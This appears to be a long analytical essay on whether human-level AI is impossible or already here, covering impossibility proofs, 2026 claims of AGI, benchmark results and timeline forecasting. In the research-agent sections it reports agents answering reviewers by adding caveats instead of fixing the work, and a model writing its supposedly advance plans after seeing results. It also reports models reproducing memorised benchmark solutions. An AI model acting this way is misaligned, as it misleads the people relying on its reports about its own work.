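Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in that situation. The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random from B is in B_s. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of n.

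Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show any of 10 in a given situation. Random guessing succeeds 1% of the time. If n is 1,000 and the margin is 1/n², a program that succeeds 1.0001% of the time is good enough. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to find such a program with non-negligible probability. She also has perfect data, access to any learning method that anyone might ever invent, and a guarantee that a suitable program exists.

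The proof relates her task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that either some fast program below a certain length predicts every label correctly, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The puzzle is to work out which is true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is NP-hard, even though the two possibilities are so far apart. A fast method for solving the puzzle would therefore also give a fast method for finding a route through every city, and most experts think no such method exists.

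Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for her own task. She could use it to solve the puzzle:

1. She treats each string as a "situation" and its label as the "behaviour", and runs her method several times.
2. She tests each program it produces on fresh examples and keeps the best.
3. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, she answers that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, she answers that none does.

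Her method should find a program that beats chance within a reasonable number of runs if a perfect program exists, and will find nothing if no perfect program exists. A fast method for her task would therefore solve the puzzle quickly too, so if the puzzle has no fast method, neither does her task.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may seem human but will behave wrongly in an enormous number of situations. The result holds even if everything a brain does is quick to compute, because finding the right program is hard. They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning, which they regard as equally open-ended.

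The flaw is in the first step, where the strings and labels have nothing to do with people. As Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the proof requires a method that works on any data a computer can generate quickly. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, and such a method could fail on the puzzle without any contradiction. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn every pattern a fast program could produce, which is roughly what theorists have known since the 1980s.

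Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People who play chess mostly make legal moves, and people who write English mostly produce grammatical sentences, so a learner can rule out a vast number of patterns before seeing any examples. Some patterns are unlearnable in practice, such as the output of a good cryptographic scrambling function, but nobody has shown that ordinary behaviour is like that. Guerzhoy compares the mistake of treating behaviour as arbitrary to calling one particular problem hard because it belongs to a class that includes hard problems.

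He also applies the proof to ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same if one replaces human behaviour with the labels, so the proof would show that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it well in 2012.

Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that photographs in a collection have a fixed size, whereas their theorem concerns how the difficulty grows. Guerzhoy gives a simpler example that avoids this objection. Learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above a certain level is easy for pictures of any size, yet the same proof would imply that it is intractable. The focus on growth is also a weakness of the theorem, because people only ever face situations of limited complexity, and the theorem gives no figure for the computation needed to learn to handle those.

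One attempt to repair the proof would use the fact that people can follow instructions. If someone has a pencil, paper and a method for encrypting messages, some of their behaviour will be as hard to learn as the encryption. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become much easier if the examples include the person's written working. If the examples leave out a secret key, predicting the result is impossible, but this is uninteresting because another person couldn't predict it either, and a machine with the key and the instructions could do the encryption itself.

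According to Neerlandistiek's (2024) account of a talk by van Rooij, learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That qualification is crucial because every successful learner makes assumptions. The networks that mastered ImageNet were designed to look for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which suits photographs but would be useless for random strings. The no-free-lunch theorems already implied that a learner needs some assumption about the world. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never discover the right assumptions for human behaviour, but no one has proved that we can't.

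In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest repeat the claim that the Sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. They cite the 2024 theorem for this, but don't explain why human behaviour should be as hard to learn as the worst case.

Children are a problem for the theorem too, because they learn to behave like the people around them largely from examples, and they do much better than 1.0001%. Presumably they can do this because evolution gave them brains that suit the task. If so, a machine with similar built-in assumptions could learn to do it too, although someone would first have to find those assumptions. Evolution's search may have taken something like 10⁴¹ operations, so finding them could still take too much computation, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

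### A gamble that ruins the typical player

Landgrebe and Smith make the boldest claim of the four, that AGI is mathematically impossible. Besides objecting to the argument from physics, they give their own argument for impossibility, based on ergodicity.

A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, someone who rolls a die a million times will average about 3.5, and so will a million people who each roll a die once.

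Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters that doesn't work this way. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so the typical player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100 and plays 100 rounds, expected wealth is about £13,000, while the typical player has about 50p. Only about one player in seven finishes ahead, and a few extremely lucky ones account for most of the average, so the average is a very poor prediction of what will happen to a particular player.

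Landgrebe and Smith think that machine learning makes the same kind of mistake. Training reduces a model's average error on past examples. That average is a good guide to future errors only if future situations come from the same distribution as the examples. In their view, future situations will not, because people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that depend on their history. Each remark in a conversation, for instance, can change what both speakers want from the next one. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no sample of human behaviour is adequate, and that nobody can obtain the model a machine would need.

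They are right that the usual guarantees of learning theory fail when the distribution changes, but this doesn't prove that learning must fail. Their own example shows this, because the gamble is very easy to model. A player's wealth is non-ergodic and unpredictable, but the rule that changes it stays the same, so anyone who watched a few dozen rounds could work out the two multipliers and decline to play.

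Landgrebe and Smith warn that this example doesn't generalise, since real complex systems lack such recurrent patterns. But the human world must have some, or experience would be useless to people too. They accept that partial models of complex systems exist, and that language models get syntax mostly right. So the disagreement is about how much regularity a machine has to capture, and they have no measure of that. A proof of impossibility needs measurable quantities as much as an enabling theory does, and their term "adequate model" doesn't provide one.

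Brains pose a further problem for Landgrebe and Smith's argument. They accept that brains are physical and handle non-ergodic processes, so a physical system can cope with an unpredictable world without anyone having written down the equations of that world. They argue that a machine couldn't do the same because computers run algorithms and algorithms implement mathematical models, so a computer can reproduce only what somebody has managed to model.

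### Does matching a person require modelling one?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university as Smith, answered the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023). He distinguishes the claim that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems well enough from the claim that no method could ever exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second and compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but Rapaport finds evidence only for the first. Landgrebe and Smith use Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop to define mathematical impossibility, but they offer no such proof of their own.

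They consider the possibility that someone will invent better mathematics, but answer that this would take a revolution larger than the invention of calculus, and that leading scientists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, had ruled it out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and adds that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. Simon Newcomb was also a leading authority when he wrongly doubted that anyone would fly.

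Rapaport's more important objection is that AGI doesn't need a perfect model of a person. He distinguishes emulating a system, which means copying how it works in detail, from simulating it, which in his usage means getting the same results by any method. For example, two programs can sort a list into the same order using different steps. Human abilities also vary, so a machine only has to come within the human range, without duplicating any particular person.

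Human-level machine intelligence also doesn't need a perfect model of the world. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the sort of reliability that mathematical proof provides, but human drivers don't have that either. A reasonable standard would be that the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do, even if some are of new kinds. A machine might misunderstand a cry for help in an emergency, but a frightened person might too.

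Rapaport goes further and argues that leaving things out is what makes thinking possible. A hot-air balloon pilot needs to know the temperature of the air but would gain nothing from knowing the position of every molecule in it. A creature that noticed everything would be too overwhelmed to act. If people succeed with partial models, machines may too.

This seems right, and to answer it Landgrebe and Smith would probably have to show first that people do more than use partial models. Evolution produced us without a model, by keeping what worked. Training does the same in a different way, and neither process requires anyone to write equations for the finished system. A trained network is arguably a model itself, and Landgrebe and Smith do count it as one. But then their claim that it will always be inadequate is a prediction about how networks perform, which mathematics alone can't establish.

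Rapaport thought that the language models available in 2023 only appeared to understand, and that AGI would probably require combining them with older methods based on explicit rules and common-sense knowledge. He likens Landgrebe and Smith's argument to proving that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough. Such a proof would be correct about ladders but wouldn't rule out rockets. The analogy doesn't show that another method would produce AGI, and Rapaport doesn't claim to know which combination of methods would work.

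Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail tests that keep presenting new problems unlike anything in their training. If machines kept passing such tests as well as people do, it would be hard to maintain that the necessary models cannot be obtained.

### Running out of better chips

Tim Dettmers, who works on making large models run efficiently, bases his objection on the resources that computation requires. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025), he argues that people discussing AGI treat computation as abstract and forget that it happens in physical machines.

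A chip has to bring two numbers together before it can multiply them, and moving them takes time and energy. Manufacturers have made the parts that calculate much cheaper, but moving data has improved more slowly and now limits many AI programs. According to Dettmers, the graphics processors used for AI stopped getting much better for their price in about 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have relied on improvements they can make only once: they added special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, put faster memory next to the processor, and cut the space for each number from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4. Going from 16 bits to 4 lets the same memory hold four times as many numbers, but a number needs at least one bit, so the cuts can't continue for long. He expected the remaining gains, from better ways of connecting chips in a rack, to run out in 2026 or 2027.

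This matters because error falls slowly with scale. In the earlier example, a hundred times as much computation cut a model's total error by only 4%. While chips improved exponentially, falling prices offset much of the cost of using more computation. If chips stop improving, the cost of each further gain rises exponentially, and Dettmers thought that one or perhaps two years of useful scaling remained. In his title, he also uses "AGI" in a demanding sense that includes physical work, which would require capable robots as well as better models.

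Dan Fu, a computer scientist who also works on making models run efficiently, replied soon afterwards that developers were far from fully using the hardware they already had. He estimated that leading training runs used only about 20% of their chips' theoretical computing power. Some earlier runs had reached nearly half, so better software alone might more than double the useful computation. He added that the models in use at the end of 2025 had been trained on older chips and smaller clusters than the ones companies were then installing. Dettmers could accept most of this and reply that it only postpones the limit, because going from 20% to 100% is a fivefold gain that can happen only once.

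Nvidia's newest chips don't settle the argument. In January 2026, Nvidia said its new Rubin processor had 1.6 times as many transistors as the previous generation, moved data to and from memory 2.8 times as fast, and trained models in 4-bit numbers up to 3.5 times as fast. The claimed gain in training speed is larger than the gain in transistors, which fits Dettmers's view that much of the progress comes from specialised design. The gain in memory speed fits his view less well, because he had counted fast memory among the improvements that were already used up. But these are the manufacturer's own figures, and they leave out price, while his claim was about performance for the price. Wright's law suggests that even a chip that never improves can become cheaper as factories make more of it.

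Dettmers's argument does better than the other three on two of the five tests, because it uses measurable quantities and could be proved wrong within a year or two. It is also the narrowest, because it concerns only today's kind of chip. The brain runs on 20 watts and, if Carlsmith's estimate is right, does about 35 times as much computation per watt as an H100, which can draw 700 watts. In the comments under the post, Jeff Brower contrasted the brain's power use with the megawatts that AI systems need, and another reader asked why Dettmers had ignored analogue chips, which might be far more efficient.

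By the same estimate, a single H100 may already be fast enough to *run* a human-level program. A limit on chips would then matter mainly because it restricts how much training developers can do while they look for the program. Dettmers argued in an earlier essay that matching the brain takes about a million times Carlsmith's figure. In reply, *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* argues that his analysis would be much more reasonable if it were about emulating a whole brain. A machine that reached the same results in another way might need far less computation.

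### What a failed proof leaves open

Guerzhoy says he has not proved the opposite of the claim he criticises, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. The same caution applies to all four replies, because refuting an argument that something is impossible does not show that it can be built. Newcomb's argument against flying machines was flawed, but the Wrights still had to build one to show that it could be done.

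The failure of these proofs is some evidence that no simple barrier exists, because capable people have looked for one. The evidence isn't strong, because we still have no definition of intelligence as precise as the definitions Turing and Church needed for their proof.

A barrier to human-level intelligence can't apply to every physical system, because human brains are physical systems. It could apply to computers in particular, but only if neurons use some physics that computers can't imitate, and there is little sign of that. Or it could apply to the ways of building AGI that people can afford. Van Rooij and Dettmers both looked for this last kind of barrier, which remains the most plausible. A sound proof that training on human data takes more computation than anyone could pay for would make that route infeasible, even though AGI would still be physically possible.

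## Has the question been settled by building such a system?

If someone had already built a machine with human-level intelligence, nobody would need a theory showing that it could be built, or an answer to the impossibility proofs. No theory had shown beforehand that a computer could beat the world chess champion, but IBM's Deep Blue settled that question by beating Garry Kasparov in May 1997.

IBM and Kasparov had agreed in advance on what counted as winning. Kasparov chose his moves during the games, so IBM could not have stored all the right replies. IBM only had to show that its machine could play chess. Someone who claims to have built a human-level machine also needs a target fixed in advance and problems the machine hasn't seen. But they have to show that it succeeds across the full range of intellectual work, which no single match can test.

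### The announcements

In the *Nature* essay *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made the most careful case that human-level machine intelligence has already been built. They concluded that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

They look for the kind of evidence of intelligence that people accept from one another. According to Johnson's article for the University of California, they divide it into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific work, which they don't require because few people manage it. They say the best language models already meet the first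 two.

In a 2025 Turing test, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. The conversations lasted five minutes, and the researchers had told GPT-4.5 what sort of character to play. Without those instructions, the judges picked it only 36% of the time.

Comparing machines with people in this way is fair up to a point. Human abilities tend to go together, so an olympiad medal is good evidence of a teenager's other abilities. Someone who can prove hard theorems can nearly always plan a holiday too. Machine abilities may not go together in the same way, so researchers have to test more of them directly.

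Company leaders made bolder claims with less argument when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Talking to reporters about when people would later say AGI had arrived, he said, "I think it might be about this model." But when asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

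Three days later, Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes Brockman's reply that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". If any of these models could mark the beginning, no one has settled on a standard for what counts as AGI.

Days before the launch, Sam Altman reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* quotes him as saying on a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The singularity usually means the point at which machines overtake people and begin improving themselves very fast.

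Huang had also declared AGI achieved in the spring, and that time he gave a definition. According to R&D World, an AI agent only had to create an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. Building a company like Nvidia is part of the intellectual work that people do, so by his own account these agents could not do all of it.

### The denials

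Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and that Astra met only one or two of the ten items on Marcus's own list. However, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* points out that Marcus had helped develop an earlier definition of AGI and was now using a harder list, parts of which looked more like superintelligence. Sceptics, like proponents, have to define AGI before judging whether a system meets the definition.

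Quattrociocchi and colleagues had already replied to the *Nature* essay. They cite an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources, often with the same results. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often withheld judgment, whereas the models tended to give confident verdicts even if the prompt mentioned the uncertainty. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models judge differently from people. But misplaced confidence is also a fault in the answers, so a good enough performance test would detect it.

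They also cite an economist's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which they find hard to reconcile with general intelligence. That estimate dates from 2025 and concerned weaker systems. Companies can also take years to reorganise around a new technology, so a small economic effect is only weak evidence about what the machines can do.

### One model, two scores

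The most disputed test result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation that runs the test first had about 500 members of the public play. For each level, it set the human baseline at the median number of actions among the people who finished.

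ARC Prize tested Astra on unpublished games and reported two sets of scores on launch day. "Reasoning effort" is a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. A language model retains nothing between requests except what the harness sends it again. The Standard harness sends back only the notes that the model wrote down, and discards the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and condenses long histories so that they still fit in the model's input.

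Most of the gap therefore comes from memory. Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at $18,817 against $26,098.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large rise. In July, OpenAI had reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history roughly tripled Sol's results.

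The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, since they all play under the same conditions. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a machine with people, because the people who set the baseline could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. ARC Prize partly disagrees, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

Using the adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected machines to keep needing more actions than people. Still, it wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it was not changing its standard. The games in ARC-AGI-3 gave Astra unfamiliar problems, but they have fixed rules and definite goals, which most work doesn't, and they cover only a small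 part of what people do.

### Six days of research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something much closer to a job. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS (formerly NIPS). An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper. It had $3,000 to spend on the model and more for computing. It also had full access to the web, but it couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published them. The researchers who had submitted the original papers then graded the results as they would any conference submission.

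The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents proposed ideas much like the researchers' own, then dropped them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent. They also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. Over dozens of rounds, these systems never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways.

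Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers may have been biased, since they knew a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems but think the papers were bad enough that bias made little difference. The standard was also high, since most well-educated adults couldn't write an acceptable NeurIPS paper either. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that these agents could replace researchers than against the claim that they match an ordinary educated person.

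In November 2026, the blog One Useful Thing described asking a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, to find an open question in entrepreneurship research and write a paper on it. The model found that when Colorado cut its fee for registering a company from $50 to $1, registrations rose by about 17%, apparently without a matching rise in real business activity. The blog's author, who teaches entrepreneurship, thought the work was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students and close to a real contribution.

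The paper was 182 pages long because the model responded to every criticism by adding another analysis and never cut anything. Kirgis's agents had handled criticism similarly. Although he had asked the model to commit to its methods in advance, it wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results. His test was informal, and no person had fully checked the paper, so the test suggests progress but isn't a substitute for repeating the experiment with the original authors as judges.

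### Have the machines seen the answers?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that high benchmark scores show little, because developers train models on so much of the web that the training data often includes the test questions and their answers. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to fix real bugs in public software. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after finding that several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

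OpenAI also audited 138 problems that a strong model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the tests rejected correct solutions. Such tests lower scores, which is the opposite effect of leaked answers. They also make very high scores suspicious, because a model that always wrote correct code would still fail some of the problems unless it had seen what the tests required.

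When other researchers built a harder version from private code, leading models scored about 23%, compared with over 70% for similar models on the original. Landgrebe and Smith concede that part of the gap comes from the harder problems.

They describe a different weakness in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. Suppose a company enters ten equally good versions, and luck typically moves each score by about ten points. The best score will then be about fifteen points too high on average.

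These are good reasons to distrust a table of scores on public tests. They apply less to ARC-AGI-3, which used unpublished games, although ARC Prize had to send those games to OpenAI's servers to test the model. They don't apply to problems that nobody had solved, because the answers can't have been in the training data.

OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved one of these, the cycle double cover conjecture from the 1970s. According to the conjecture, in any network that stays connected when any one link is cut, one can choose loops that together use every link exactly twice. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved a more famous conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. He wrote that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines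 to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

If that report is right, memorised answers can't explain the result. People still have to check that the Lean statement matches the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians understand it, but that is far easier than checking the proof. Companies may also have tried many problems and announced only the successes. That would make the models less reliable than they look, but a correct proof would be just as much of an achievement. However, Alpoge worked on the proof too, so the result doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. Mathematics is also unusual in that a machine can check conclusively whether it has succeeded.

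Landgrebe and Smith accept that flawed benchmarks don't show that machines lack the abilities. A checked proof that settles an unsolved problem counts against their prediction that machines will fail on new material, at least in mathematics, because unsolved problems are about as new as problems can be.

### Which definitions have the machines met?

The best models of December 2026 still fail many office tasks. AutomationBench tests whether a model can carry out a multi-step business process. Astra scored 41.4% on it in September, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 53.9% and Fable 5.2 51.4%, according to Anthropic's figures in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Newer models aren't better at everything. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged that GPT-6.2 Astra, which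 OpenAI released that month, was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways.

| Definition | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: adequate conversation and expert performance in several fields | Yes, on the evidence they accept |
| One Useful Thing: as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer | "Almost", in its author's view |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks on ten abilities of a well-educated adult | Probably not, because notes within one task are a poor substitute for lasting memory |
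| ARC Prize: able to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently | Shown only for small games |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work, with little supervision | No |
| Hassabis: all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind | No |

Nobody has yet demonstrated a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work. Machines have matched or beaten experts on many problems with a clear test of success. There is much weaker evidence that they can do this on long projects in which the worker has to notice, without being told, that the work isn't good enough.

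## How much should the lack of a theory change forecasts of when?

Forecasters offer dates for human-level machine intelligence even without a tested theory. At the end of 2026, these dates range from 2027 to the middle of the century and beyond. Some people who expect a long wait cite the missing theory as their reason.

To see how much the theory matters, it helps to split a forecast into two cases. Call present methods sufficient if companies can reach human-level machine intelligence by training larger and better neural networks in roughly the ways they do now, with plenty of engineering but no fundamentally new idea. If p is the probability that present methods are sufficient, the probability of AGI by a given date is

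p × (probability by then if they are sufficient) + (1 − p) × (probability by then if they are not)

Suppose a forecaster is estimating the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035. She might say 70% if present methods are sufficient, to allow for wars, bans and investors losing patience. She might say 5% if they aren't, because someone would have to find the new idea and develop it within nine years. These figures are illustrative. If p, the probability that present methods are sufficient, is 0.6, her overall forecast is 0.42 + 0.02, or 44%. If p is 0.9, it is 63.5%.

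A theory that passed the five tests using present methods would move p close to 1 and the forecast to about 70%, while a proof that those methods must fail would move p close to 0 and the forecast to about 5%. Until one of these exists, p is a judgement, and two people who differ by 30 points on p but agree about everything else will differ by about 20 points on the forecast.

A forecaster who chooses 0.6 has already allowed for the missing theory. She thinks there is a 60% chance that settling the matter would raise her forecast to 70% and a 40% chance that it would lower it to 5%. Her current forecast of 44% is the weighted average of the two, so lowering it further because there is no theory would count the same uncertainty twice.

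### When the argument itself may be wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same formula to calculations of very unlikely disasters, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. An expert's figure is the probability of the disaster *if the expert's argument is sound*. Suppose an expert puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and if it is, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the expert's figure.

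This correction can be large even for a moderate forecast. In the example above, it lowered 70% to 44%. Ord and his colleagues say it matters mainly for extreme probabilities, and in their example of a moderate risk it changes 10% only to 10.001%. But they had in mind arguments that are very likely to be sound, and the argument that present methods will lead to AGI is much less likely to be sound.

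The lack of a theory can also raise the forecast probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, listed ten things that must happen for AI to do most human work for under $25 an hour by 2043. They multiplied the ten probabilities and got 0.4%. If there is a 10% chance that their framework is badly wrong, and a 20% chance of such an AI in that case, the total is about 2.4%, or six times their figure, and most of it comes from the possibility that the framework is wrong.

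Little of their pessimism comes from the lack of a theory. They wrote that no one knows how to invent the necessary algorithms, yet they gave this step a 60% chance. They gave only a 16% chance to getting the running cost low enough, partly because they estimated that the brain does at least 100,000 times as many operations per second as Carlsmith thought would probably be enough. They also required good cheap robots, an enormous expansion of chip factories, and machines that learn faster than people. A machine that did only intellectual work, at any price, would need none of these four steps. Without them, the remaining probabilities multiply to about 23%.

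### Counting the years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked when someone who knows almost nothing about how AI works should expect AGI. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Every year this person learns how much effort researchers have put in, and that they haven't built AGI yet.

Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of success after n failures in a row is 1/(n + 2) on the next attempt. Treating the 64 years up to 2020 as failed attempts gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year, and about 20% by 2036. But the same rule would have given an absurd 50% chance of success in the first year.

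Davidson therefore chose a more sensible chance for the first year. If it is 1/300, then in his simplest version the chance after n failures is 1/(300 + n). After the 70 years from 1956 to 2026, that is 1/370. The probability that the next ten years all fail is

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

because all the numbers in between cancel. This comes to 97.4%, so the chance of AGI within ten years is about 2.6%.

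In this model, seventy years of failure have only reduced the yearly chance of success from 1/300 to 1/370. The unfulfilled promises AI researchers have made since the 1950s are therefore weak evidence. The first-year chance matters much more. Starting at 1/100 gives a 5.6% chance of success in the next ten years, and starting at 1/1000 gives 0.9%. Davidson chose that range by looking at other technologies, such as ambitious but feasible ones that a serious field was explicitly trying to build.

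Years are also a crude measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. When Davidson counted researchers' work instead of calendar years, his central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. Counting computation instead gave 15%. He combined the three, starting with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and got about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18% by 2036.

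A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a later explanation of the method, objected that a "first trial" for AGI makes no sense, let alone giving it a probability. Davidson had argued that the trials are only a way of spreading one's belief over how much effort AGI will take, so they needn't be real events. That seems a fair answer, though it leaves the most important number to judgement.

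The bigger objection is that the person in isolation has never seen a language model. Davidson deliberately left out visible progress and offered his result as a starting point to be updated with other evidence. The size of the update depends on how much more likely the abilities of today's models are to appear if AGI is less than ten years away than if it isn't. If they are 20 times as likely, 2.6% becomes 35%. If they are only three times as likely, it becomes about 7%. Without a theory connecting today's abilities to human-level intelligence, forecasters have to guess this ratio.

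The method may be most useful for the second half of the two-part forecast. If present methods turn out to be insufficient, we are closer to the position of the person in isolation, and a figure such as 5% for nine years looks reasonable. That figure could still be too low, because AI systems already do some of the work of AI research and might help find the missing idea.

### The time-horizon trend

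Most recent forecasts rely on visible progress, and many of them use a chart from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. It fits an S-shaped curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a horizon of 14 hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 14 hours, although the model may finish much sooner.

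Eli Lifland and host Daniel Filan discussed some quirks of the measurements in AXRP's episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Some of the human times are estimates. The rest come only from people who finished, so a task that defeats nearly everyone but takes one gifted person an hour counts as a one-hour task.

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but estimates of the rate differ. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) used doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months. Over two years, the horizon grows 11-fold if it doubles every 210 days and 64-fold if it doubles every 4 months.

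New data can't easily settle which is right, because the tests are nearly too easy for the best models. If a model solves almost every task, there is little data to show where its success would drop off. METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Turning the trend into a date also requires deciding what horizon is long enough. The table assumes a horizon of 16 hours in April 2026 and a working year of 2,000 hours.

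| Horizon required | Doublings | Date if they take 4 months each | Date if they take 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.4 | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
| One working year | 7.0 | Summer 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| Three working years | 8.6 | Early 2029 | Spring 2031 |
| A hundred working years | 13.6 | Autumn 2030 | Spring 2034 |

Under exponential growth, even a large change in the target moves the forecast date relatively little. A hundred-year target is 1,200 times as long as a one-month target, but at the faster rate it is reached only about three and a half years later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, cut the horizon he thought necessary for fully automated coding from three years to one in the spring of 2026. At the faster rate, this brings the date forward by about six months.

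But the table depends on the assumption that *some* horizon on METR's tasks is sufficient. Nobody has shown this, even for software. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to fully automated coding. A horizon for human-level intelligence would have to cover much work that METR's tasks leave out, including work with no clear test of success.

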